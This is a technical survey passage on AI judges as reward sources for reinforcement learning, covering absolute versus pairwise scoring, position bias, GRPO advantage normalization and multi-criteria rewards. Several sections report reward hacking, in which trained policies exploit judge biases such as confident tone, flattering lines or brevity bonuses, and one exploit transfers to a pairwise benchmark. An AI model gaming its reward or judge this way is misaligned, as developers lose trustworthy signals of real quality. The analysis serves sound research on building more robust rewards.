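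The absolute scores changed when a response broke an instruction but not when its tone changed, so they were not simply insensitive. But breaking one of three instructions is a large fault. Two attempts by the same policy often differ by less, and the experiment does not show whether absolute scores can separate responses that similar.

For smaller differences, the evidence favors comparison. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both ways. Absolute scores from 0 to 100 tied in 59.8% of pairs, while pairwise verdicts tied in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the absolute scores tied although the reference scores differed. The pairwise verdicts on these pairs were right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones, so GPT-5 could detect many differences that its absolute scores did not show. But when the judge had to pick the best of four responses, comparing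 all pairs did worse than absolute scoring after Landesberg accounted for the tokens used, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar gap between formats with two older OpenAI models and 29 pairs of similarly good responses. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When each judge compared the same pair 50 times, in random order, an average of only 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan concludes that comparison can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. But a judge that chose at random would split its verdicts almost evenly, so these judges were responding to something stable in the responses, though the data do not show whether it was quality or style.

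A reward's usefulness for training depends on how much an irrelevant feature moves it relative to how much a real improvement does. If a confident tone and a corrected error each raise an absolute score by 0.1 points, training rewards both equally, however rarely the scores change. A pairwise judge whose win probability rises by 10 percentage points for the tone and 30 for the correction is easier to distract but gives a better signal. Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Landesberg measured this ratio for small differences in quality.

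The number of ties depends mostly on the format. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 15,406 responses in five formats. Two randomly chosen responses tied 50% to 58% of the time when the judge could only accept or reject, 24% to 30% on a scale from 1 to 5, 10% to 14% on a scale from 0 to 100, and 4% to 7% when the score was an average win probability from pairwise comparisons. The format explained 97% of the variation in these rates, and the choice of judge less than 1%. However, the win probabilities agreed less well with GPT-4's reference scores than the scores from 0 to 100 did, at least partly because of position bias.

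### Distractors and newer judges

The closest replication with judges from 2026 used speech instead of text. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made recordings six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that compared clips preferred the louder one, with an average preference of 0.58, where 0.5 means no preference. The preference was much less clear when judges scored each clip separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the specialized judge SQ-LLM gave both identical scores, although it preferred the louder one in pairs.

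Human listeners also preferred the louder clips, at a rate of 0.61, so the judges may share a human bias. The judges differed more from listeners when one clip expressed the same meaning in a richer sentence. They preferred the richer version at an average rate of 0.71, compared with 0.55 for listeners. When judges scored each clip separately, the richer version had no consistent advantage. But the speaker's emotional tone significantly changed the scores of four of the five judges that scored clips separately.

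Judges of edited images show the same weakness. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) found in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* that an invented majority opinion raised the absolute ratings of all five judges they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Kimi K2.5's ratings changed by about half a point out of 10 on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points when nothing had changed.

Scalar reward models score one response at a time, but their scores are continuous and almost never tie, so they help to separate the effect of judging one response at a time from the effect of a coarse scale. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added distractors to the worse response in a pair and measured how often correct preferences became wrong. For an assertive tone, the rates were 6% to 28% among seven reward models and 6% to 68% among 11 judges that compared the responses. The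 models differed in size and training, so this is not a controlled comparison of formats. But it shows that a judge that sees only one response at a time can still be easy to distract, which suggests that coarse scores explain part of the robustness that Tripathi and colleagues found.

### Position bias and order swapping

Comparison also allows position bias. Gondara and colleagues separated it from real preference by judging pairs in both orders, with verdicts from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a response and b its preference for the first position, the verdicts are

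v₁ = q + b when the response comes first

v₂ = −q + b when it comes second

The position bias, b, is half the sum of the two verdicts, and q is half their difference. On average, b was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favored the second position, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which favored the first.

The judges also compared responses with identical copies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time. Since some pairwise judges usually call a tie when there is no difference, the low tie rates in the formatting experiment may be due more to the distractors than to a general tendency to avoid ties.

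Swapping the order of the two options can change a large share of verdicts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, swapping reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts, while asking again reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. For text, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that 2.9% to 7.6% of verdicts changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated comparisons in a fixed order. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a panel of open models chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped.

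Random noise cannot explain a reversal rate above 50% when the two responses swap positions. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, regardless of position, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q, its verdicts disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. The judge Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. Under the second model, that corresponds to picking the same position 88% of the time.

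Stronger judges generally show less position bias. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But this measure can miss bias, because a judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others may still average 50%. The bias can also be strong in one direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second position in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first position in both orders for one.

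The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls, from 120 to 240 when comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses. Randomizing the order of each comparison needs no extra calls and removes the bias on average, but leaves it as noise in individual verdicts. A fixed order leaves the bias in place. Gondara and colleagues always put the response listed earlier in first position, and Nemotron chose the first of four listed responses as the best in 67.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected without position bias.

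Averaging a judge's preference probabilities over both presentation orders can weaken a real preference. Suppose a judge prefers response A to B with log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 62%, but adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. It picks A 92% of the time when A comes first (log-odds of 2.5) and 18% of the time when A comes second (−1.5). The average is 55%, closer to 50% than the judge's actual preference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.5 again, but this requires access to the judge's probabilities. If the developer records only the more likely verdict in each order, the result is a tie.

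Verdicts that stay the same when the two responses are swapped are still often wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answers on 60% to 69% of pairs whose verdict stayed the same, and on 47% to 51% of those whose verdict changed. Treating the changed verdicts as ties therefore discards little information, but many errors remain among the unchanged ones. Swapping also cannot correct a preference for a confident tone, because a response has the same tone in either position. Tripathi and colleagues found flips in 35% of cases even though they had judged every pair in both orders.

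### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can train a judge to give compatible answers when it scores responses separately and when it compares them in pairs. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this in three stages. The judge first learned from examples with explicit criteria, then from preference data that favored judgments unaffected by features such as order and length. In the last stage, it assessed the same responses in both formats and was trained with GRPO, which used a reward for agreement between the results. The finished judge was consistent across formats in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from and 46% to 54% for seven other models.

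About a third of its judgments still conflicted, and a judge that prefers flattery in both formats would pass this test. To reduce the effect of distractors, Zhou and colleagues trained a judge on pairs in which the worse response had the appealing feature. This cut the share of correct verdicts that a bias overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%, while ordinary training without such pairs cut it to 20.7%. However, accuracy on four general benchmarks was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after the ordinary training.

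Another approach uses pairwise preferences to make absolute scores more discriminating. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained an image judge this way with a method much like IRPM, and again found that a Bradley-Terry reward pushed scores to the extremes. Such training can improve resolution, but the absolute scores can inherit any bias in the preferences.

### Which errors a policy exploits

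A policy can exploit a judge's error only if something in the policy's own responses triggers it. For example, if a judge prefers a confident tone, training can make that tone more common. When a group of responses comes from the same policy, position bias makes the reward noisier but does not consistently favor any way of writing, because the policy does not control where each response appears.

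Coarse scores offer little protection against this. In the earlier example, a confident tone raised the judge's impression by 0.3 points. After rounding, the score stayed the same 70% of the time and rose by a full point the other 30%, so the average gain was still 0.3. Over thousands of prompts, the policy can learn from that average even though most individual scores don't change.

The format of a judge's scoring may matter less when developers use the judge only once, to select training examples. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on selected data, and no format beat another according to more than one of four evaluation judges. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of several percentage points in win rate. The models also couldn't find the judge's errors by trial and error, as models can in reinforcement learning.

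Liu and colleagues gave policies that chance in a controlled experiment comparing judges with and without reasoning. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its absolute scores. They then used these judges to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original policy nor giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it, although the rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the standard to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed less with the standard, at 0.86, yet gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the policies trained with that judge. Agreement on a fixed set of responses therefore did not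 predict how well a judge would work in training.

The reasoning judges succeeded by this measure only if they had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Judges trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone also led to reward hacking. One high-scoring policy misled judges in a way that also worked on a benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares responses in pairs. In creative writing, the policy beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time. A policy trained on absolute scores can therefore learn to exploit an error that a different judge also makes when comparing responses in pairs.

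Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with pairwise judges, using each response's win rate within its group as the reward. Training took about six times as long with the same resources. Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked the reward, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high but misleading scores. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 86%, and the policy trained with absolute scores scored 39%. But the pairwise judge was also twice as large, so the difference does not show that policies exploit comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

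## Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's spread

The judge's scores, with their errors, reach the policy only after the training algorithm has rescaled them. GRPO does this in two operations. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

m = (1/G) Σ r_j

s = √( (1/G) Σ (r_j − m)² )

Here m is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, or spread. If four condolence letters score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their mean score is 7. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so s = √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The advantages are therefore −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

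Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give the same advantages as scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. Subtracting the mean removes the overall level, so four poor letters look the same as four good ones. Dividing by the spread then removes the size of the differences, so a gap of a tenth of a point counts as much as a gap of a full point.

After the division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose rewards differ. With two responses, the advantages are always −1 and +1, so only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is √7, or 2.65. A response gets this advantage when the other seven tie below it, whether the gap is five points or a hundredth of a point. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Most implementations add a small constant, ε, to s to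 avoid dividing by zero.

### Subtracting the mean

Let b_i be the average reward of the other responses in the group, which is the baseline that RLOO uses. Then

r_i − m = ((G − 1) / G) · (r_i − b_i)

For the letter with a score of 8, the average of the other scores, b_i, is 6.67. The difference is 1.33, and three quarters of that is 1, the same as 8 − 7. Because b_i is a valid baseline, the expected update for a prompt is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the policy's expected reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for pass-or-fail rewards. The factor doesn't vary between prompts, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

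This result requires that a response's reward does not depend on the rest of the group. Absolute scores meet this condition, but win rates within the group do not.

A common complaint is that relative scoring rewards the best of a bad group. This is true of a single update. If a group scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 9, training makes the letter with a 3 more likely, although it is a bad letter. But the complaint does not hold for the average over many groups. Suppose a policy writes letters worth 1 point half the time, 3 points 40% of the time and 8 points 10% of the time, which gives an average of 2.5. About two thirds of groups of four contain no 8-point letter, and in most of those groups the 3-point letters get a positive advantage. Averaged over all groups, a letter's advantage before division is ¾ × (score − 2.5):

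| Letter's score | Share of letters | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 40% | +0.4 |
| 8 | 10% | +4.1 |

The 3-point letters gain a little because they are better than what the policy usually writes, and replacing 1-point letters with them raises the expected score. Once the policy's average rises above 3, these letters have a negative advantage on average. Absolute scores with a perfect baseline would push the policy in the same directions.

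If the policy never writes a good letter, training can only favor some bad letters over others. Keeping the absolute level of the scores would not change this, because the policy would still be learning only from its own samples.

### Dividing by the spread changes the objective

Dividing by the spread weights some prompts more than others, so the algorithm no longer maximizes the average reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows what it maximizes instead when rewards are pass-or-fail.

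Let p be the chance that the policy's response to a prompt passes. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Both are fixed numbers for the prompt, so the division can move outside the average:

E[ (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Without the division, the result would be ∇p, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. With it, each prompt's gradient has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p:

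d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore increases the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average pass rate p. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.10 to that prompt's term, while raising it from 1% to 6% adds 0.29. Both improvements would raise the average pass rate by the same amount.

Other ways of rescaling the rewards lead to other objectives. The table shows the weight each objective gives to a small improvement in the pass rate, assuming large groups.

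| Rescaling | Objective | Weight at p = 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Also divide by the variance instead | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Train only on the responses that pass | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

The GRPO objective is less curved than the arcsine when the group is small or ε is larger. The objective is close to p when ε is large compared with the spread.

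Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p itself. For a single prompt they all have the same maximum, and a policy flexible enough to pass every prompt would maximize all of them. They differ in which prompts improve first, and in which prompts get worse results when the policy cannot do well on all of them.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same arcsine objective and connects it with a method from classical statistics. The share of passes in G attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), which depends on p. Twice the arcsine of the square root of that share has a standard error of about 1/√G at almost any p. Whether this makes training more stable is an open question.

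### Whether extreme prompts gain or lose weight

Published descriptions of GRPO seem to contradict each other about how much weight it gives very easy and very hard prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that dividing by the group's spread gives these prompts too much weight, while *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that GRPO gives them too little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeats the first view, and *MCPO* (2026) repeats the second.

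The two descriptions measure different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues' point concerns the weight on each unit of improvement in the pass rate, 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at the extremes. Li, Lin and colleagues calculate the size of the whole push, √(p(1 − p)), which is highest in the middle. Both are correct, because the gradient of the pass rate is itself small at the extremes. Suppose that one parameter controls the policy's log-odds of passing. The gradient of p is then p(1 − p), and the push is this gradient times the weight:

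| Pass rate | Push without division | Weight from division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

A prompt with a 5% pass rate gets 19% as large a push as one with a 50% pass rate, and dividing by the group's spread raises this to 44%. The division therefore helps prompts with very low or very high pass rates, but those near 50% still get the largest push.

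Single groups show the same pattern. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a pass-or-fail group equals s times the difference between the average directions of its passing and failing responses. If four of eight responses pass, every advantage is +1 or −1. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the average absolute advantage is 0.66. The claim in *What Broke & Why* that extreme prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones is therefore true only for the rare response.

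Li, Lin and colleagues also write that removing the division makes the weights less uneven. The curve is flatter in absolute terms, but prompts with very high or very low pass rates lose weight relative to a 50% prompt, as the table shows. Their own remedy instead gives the difference between passing and failing responses the same weight for every prompt. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with this variant soon left more questions that the model always answered correctly, and fewer that it never did, than training with ordinary GRPO.

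Dividing by the spread has less effect in small groups, because when a prompt's pass rate is very high or very low, its responses often all pass or all fail, and such groups produce no update. With eight responses and a 5% pass rate, 66% of groups contain no pass. When these groups are included, the average update for a prompt with a 5% pass rate is 25% as large as for one with a 50% pass rate, compared with 19% without the division.

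Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with known solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total push without dividing by the spread and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

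The simulation trained 6,000 one-parameter policies, one per prompt. After 150 steps, the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with division by the group's spread and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may come from larger steps rather than the weighting, because the spread of pass-or-fail rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts, so progress on one can help or harm another.

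### How a small spread magnifies judge noise

A pass-or-fail checker makes few errors, so a difference in reward almost always reflects a real difference. An AI judge's scores vary within a group partly because the responses differ in quality (standard deviation σ_real) and partly because the judge is noisy (standard deviation σ_noise). Dividing by the group's spread gives the advantages the same overall size, however much of that spread is noise.

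Suppose the judge's noise is 0.1 points for two prompts, while the real differences between letters have a standard deviation of 1 point for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. Real differences make up 99% of the variance in the first group but only 20% in the second. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* gives a formula for the chance that an advantage has the right sign, for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean:

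P = Φ( (σ_real / σ_noise) / √(1 − 1/G) )

In groups of eight, this is almost 100% for the first prompt and 70% for the second. Dividing by the spread gives both groups equal influence on the policy. Without that division, the second group's advantages would be about a ninth the size of the first's, so the errors would do little harm.

Dividing by the spread changes how much one group counts compared with another, but not the sign or order of the advantages within a group. This can help if a judge compresses large differences in quality into small differences in score. Letters that score 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 may be almost equally good, or they may differ greatly in quality, in which case the division restores the differences. The four scores alone cannot show which is true, and GRPO always scales the scores as if the differences were large.

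*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of removing the division, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley-Terry reward model. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its score on a creative writing benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. With two other rewards that also took diversity into account, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the creative writing score rose with one and fell slightly with the other. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards.

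The results are consistent with the noise explanation, but the experiment did not vary the amount of noise. Removing the division also changes the step size and the weight of each prompt, and either change could have contributed to the improvement.

The problem also arises when rewards are fractions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If only one response in a group earns a reward, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. A different model with a control on response length trained without this problem, so the effect is not inevitable.

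### The bias after uniform groups are dropped

Yang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (January 2026) that pass-or-fail advantages are biased in groups that contain both passes and failures. Averaged over all groups, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. But a group whose answers all pass or all fail gives no update, so many algorithms discard it. In the remaining groups, the mean is on average higher than the pass rate for hard prompts and lower for easy ones.

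For a prompt with a 10% pass rate, about 43% of groups of eight have no pass. In the rest, the mean averages 17.6% instead of 10%. The table compares the average advantages in these mixed groups, before dividing by the spread, with the reward minus the true pass rate. It includes both this prompt and an easy one with a 90% pass rate.

| Prompt and response | Reward minus true pass rate | Average advantage in mixed groups |
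|---|---|---|
| Hard, passes | +0.90 | +0.79 |
| Hard, fails | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Easy, passes | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| Easy, fails | −0.90 | −0.79 |

Advantages are too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. If the pass rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, the advantage is too low in every group that has both passes and failures. For example, such a group of eight has a mean of at least 12.5%, so the baseline is always too high for a prompt with a 5% pass rate.

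Dividing by the spread does not solve the problem. At a pass rate of 5%, the true mean and spread would give a passing response an advantage of 4.36, but no response in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. Yang, Chen and colleagues also show that skipping groups whose scores are too close together can cause bias with continuous rewards. Finely graded judge scores rarely produce uniform groups, so this bias depends mainly on whether the developer filters out groups with a small spread.

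Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that policies learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. For GRPO without the division, this does not follow from the bias alone. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, so leaving them out does not change the total, which is still (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the pass rate for both hard and easy prompts. If the developer instead keeps sampling until each group is mixed, the expected update for the prompt with a 10% pass rate keeps its direction but becomes about 1.8 times as large, which gives the hard prompt more weight.

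To correct the bias, Yang, Chen and colleagues estimate the policy's general ability from earlier batches and use the estimate to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematical benchmarks. But extra weight on hard prompts could help even if the bias were harmless, so the improvement does not show that the bias had made the policies worse.

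### Dr. GRPO, batch-wide spread and historical statistics

The simplest alternative is to leave out the division by the group's spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues do this in Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They also remove the original algorithm's division of each response's contribution by its number of tokens. That division gives each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer only a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token wrong answer, so training can favor long wrong answers over short ones.

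When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on math questions with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The experiment removed the divisions by response length and by the group's spread at the same time, so it gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread alone.

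Without division by the group's spread, the size of the advantages depends on the judge's scale. Scores from 0 to 100 produce advantages ten times as large as the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer has to adjust the learning rate. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, which contains groups for many prompts, also removes this dependence on scale. It corrects for a judge that compresses all its scores, while preserving the differences in spread between groups.

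Another option is to use the mean and spread of earlier rewards. At Apple, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences and keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each cluster. The resulting advantage has two parts:

(r_i − μ)/σ = (s/σ) · A_i + (m − μ)/σ

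The first part is the GRPO advantage, rescaled so that groups with a small spread count less. The second part restores the group's mean.

The table shows the advantage of the best letter in each of the three groups from the beginning of this section. These three groups make up the batch. The historical mean is 5 and the historical spread is 2.

| Method | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 6.9, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 |
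|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Subtract the group mean only | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| Group mean, batch-wide spread | +1.73 | +1.73 | +0.17 |
| Historical mean and spread | +1.50 | −1.00 | +1.05 |

Only the historical method gives the best of the bad letters a negative advantage. The historical mean is still a baseline, though, so it does not change the average direction of the update for a prompt and does not resolve the complaint about bad groups. It usually adds noise, because it fits the individual prompt less well than the group mean does. It also brings back the judge's harshness towards a particular prompt, which the group mean cancels.

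Wang, Peters and colleagues tested their method on predicting which of four movies a user would watch next. The policy it trained was right in 65.8% of cases, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. Ten clusters gave higher rewards during training than one set of statistics for all users. The rewards came from correct predictions and the required output format, so the results do not show how the method handles a noisy AI judge.

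The evidence on dividing by the batch-wide spread is also mixed. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a policy trained on fractional rewards kept improving when the divisor was the batch-wide spread, but dividing by each group's own spread worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model.

### Several criteria

When a judge scores several criteria, the algorithm can add the scores before normalizing, or normalize each criterion first so that the one with the widest spread doesn't dominate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the second method, known as MO-GRPO, as

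A_i = Σ_k (r_ik − m_k) / s_k

where r_ik is the score of response i on criterion k, and m_k and s_k are the group's mean and spread on that criterion.

Suppose a judge scores four letters for accuracy and politeness. The letters differ greatly in accuracy but hardly at all in politeness:

| Letter | Accuracy | Politeness | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
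| A | 2 | 7.1 | −1.34 | +0.07 |
| B | 4 | 7.0 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| C | 6 | 7.0 | +0.46 | +0.45 |
| D | 8 | 6.9 | +1.34 | −0.07 |

If the algorithm adds the scores first, accuracy determines the result because its spread is much larger. If it normalizes each criterion first, a difference of 0.2 points in politeness cancels a difference of 6 points in accuracy, and the most accurate letter becomes slightly less likely. Normalizing first therefore magnifies noise in any criterion on which the responses hardly differ.

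Adding the scores first causes a similar problem when all responses score the same on the main criterion. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong but shorter answers earn a small bonus. Because only the bonus differs, dividing by the spread turns it into a full-sized advantage for the shortest wrong answer. Making the bonus smaller does not help, because the spread shrinks in proportion.

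Li, Woo and colleagues prove that adding criteria with equal weight can override the main one even without such groups. In their model, a policy chooses between a quick guess and a careful answer. Suppose the guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while the careful answer is short 10% of the time and correct 91% of the time. The expected total is 1.10 for the guess and 1.01 for the careful answer, so training ends with the policy always guessing. In their calculations, the same happened when they normalized the criteria separately before adding them.

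They found similar failures when training language models on mathematics and programming. When rewarded for both correctness and brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Giving brevity less weight delayed the decline but did not prevent it, possibly because of the groups that *EFRame* describes.

Li, Woo and colleagues address this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, which removes the reward for a short wrong answer before normalization. With this rule, the same model solved 58% of the problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. For essays or advice, an AI judge would have to decide whether the response meets the main criterion, and a mistake there would also wrongly grant or withhold credit for the other criteria.

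## Win rates, rankings and tournaments within a group

Live comparison requires a rule that turns the judge's verdicts on pairs into one reward for each response. The simplest rule uses each response's win rate against the rest of its group as its reward. Tournaments need fewer comparisons, and a judge that reads the whole group at once can rank the responses in a single call.

### Win rates over all pairs

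In a group of N responses, the win rate of response i is

w_i = (number of rivals that i beats) / (N − 1)

A tie can count as half a win. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 judge calls, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. In a group of 16, using both orders means the judge reads each response 30 times. At 1,000 tokens per response, that is 480,000 tokens per group, compared with 16,000 when the judge scores each response once.

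The time needed grows more slowly than the number of calls, because a server can process many calls at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, measured this while training an image generator on four groups per step. With eight images per group, 32 absolute scores took 3 seconds and 112 comparisons took 7. With 16 images per group, 64 scores took 5 seconds and 480 comparisons took 22. These counts amount to one comparison per pair, so the order of the two images could have influenced the verdicts.

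### The fixed advantages of a strict ranking

If the verdicts agree with a single ranking and contain no ties, the best response beats all its rivals, the next beats all but one, and so on. In a group of eight, the win rates are then always 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. Their mean is one half. The number of wins runs from 0 to N − 1 and has a variance of (N² − 1)/12, so after division by the group's spread the best response has the advantage

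A_top = ((N − 1)/2) / √((N² − 1)/12) = √(3(N − 1)/(N + 1))

For eight responses, this is √(21/9) = 1.53. The next three advantages are 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the lower half has the same values with a minus sign. Eight letters that range from dreadful to superb get these advantages, and so do eight copies of the same letter if the judge has to rank them. The top advantage depends only on group size. It is 1.34 for four responses and 1.63 for 16.

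When absolute scores lie close together, dividing by their small spread magnifies noise, which is a common argument for ranking responses instead. A strict ranking has a similar problem, because it gives full-sized advantages even to a group without real differences. It can therefore improve on normalized absolute scores in only two ways. Comparing responses may order close ones more accurately than scoring them separately, or discarding the size of the score gaps may remove errors that the policy could otherwise exploit.

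A simple model shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose the judge orders any pair correctly with probability a. A response that is truly better than k of its seven rivals then has an expected win rate of

E[w] = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) · k/7

A judge with accuracy a multiplies the true differences between responses by 2a − 1. At 60% accuracy, a fifth of each difference remains, and at 70%, two fifths. At 50%, no difference remains and the win rates are random, but dividing by their spread still produces full-sized advantages.

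Before that division, low variance in the win rates is a clue that the judge is guessing. Among eight responses, a judge that picks every winner at random produces on average a third of the variance that a strict ranking produces. Normalization removes this clue, and so does replacing the win rates with ranks.

The effect of discarding score gaps can be good or bad. Suppose four letters score 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 9.0:

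| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 6.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 6.2 | −0.50 | +0.45 |
| 9.0 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

If the last letter owes its 9.0 to a flattering first line, ranking helps by limiting the letter's advantage. In a group of eight, the limit is 1.53, whereas a single outlier can reach 2.65 when advantages are computed from scores. If the letter deserves its 9.0, the same limit weakens a correct signal. Ranking also makes the third letter more likely because of a lead of only a tenth of a point, and it does not protect against small scoring errors when responses are close. If eight letters lie within a tenth of a point of each other, a flattering line that adds two tenths to a score can lift the worst letter to the top and change its advantage from −1.53 to +1.53.

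### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on groups of eight images. When they used absolute scores as rewards, the rewards kept rising while the images got worse. With the reward model HPSv2, colors became oversaturated and quality collapsed after about 160 steps. With another, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

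Wang and colleagues trace this to what they call an "illusory advantage". Images for the same prompt received almost equal scores, and dividing by the small spread turned tiny gaps into large advantages. As this explanation predicts, the policy exploited HPSv2's scores sooner, and those scores had the smaller spread within groups. This is weak support, because the comparison covers only two reward models, which also differ in other ways.

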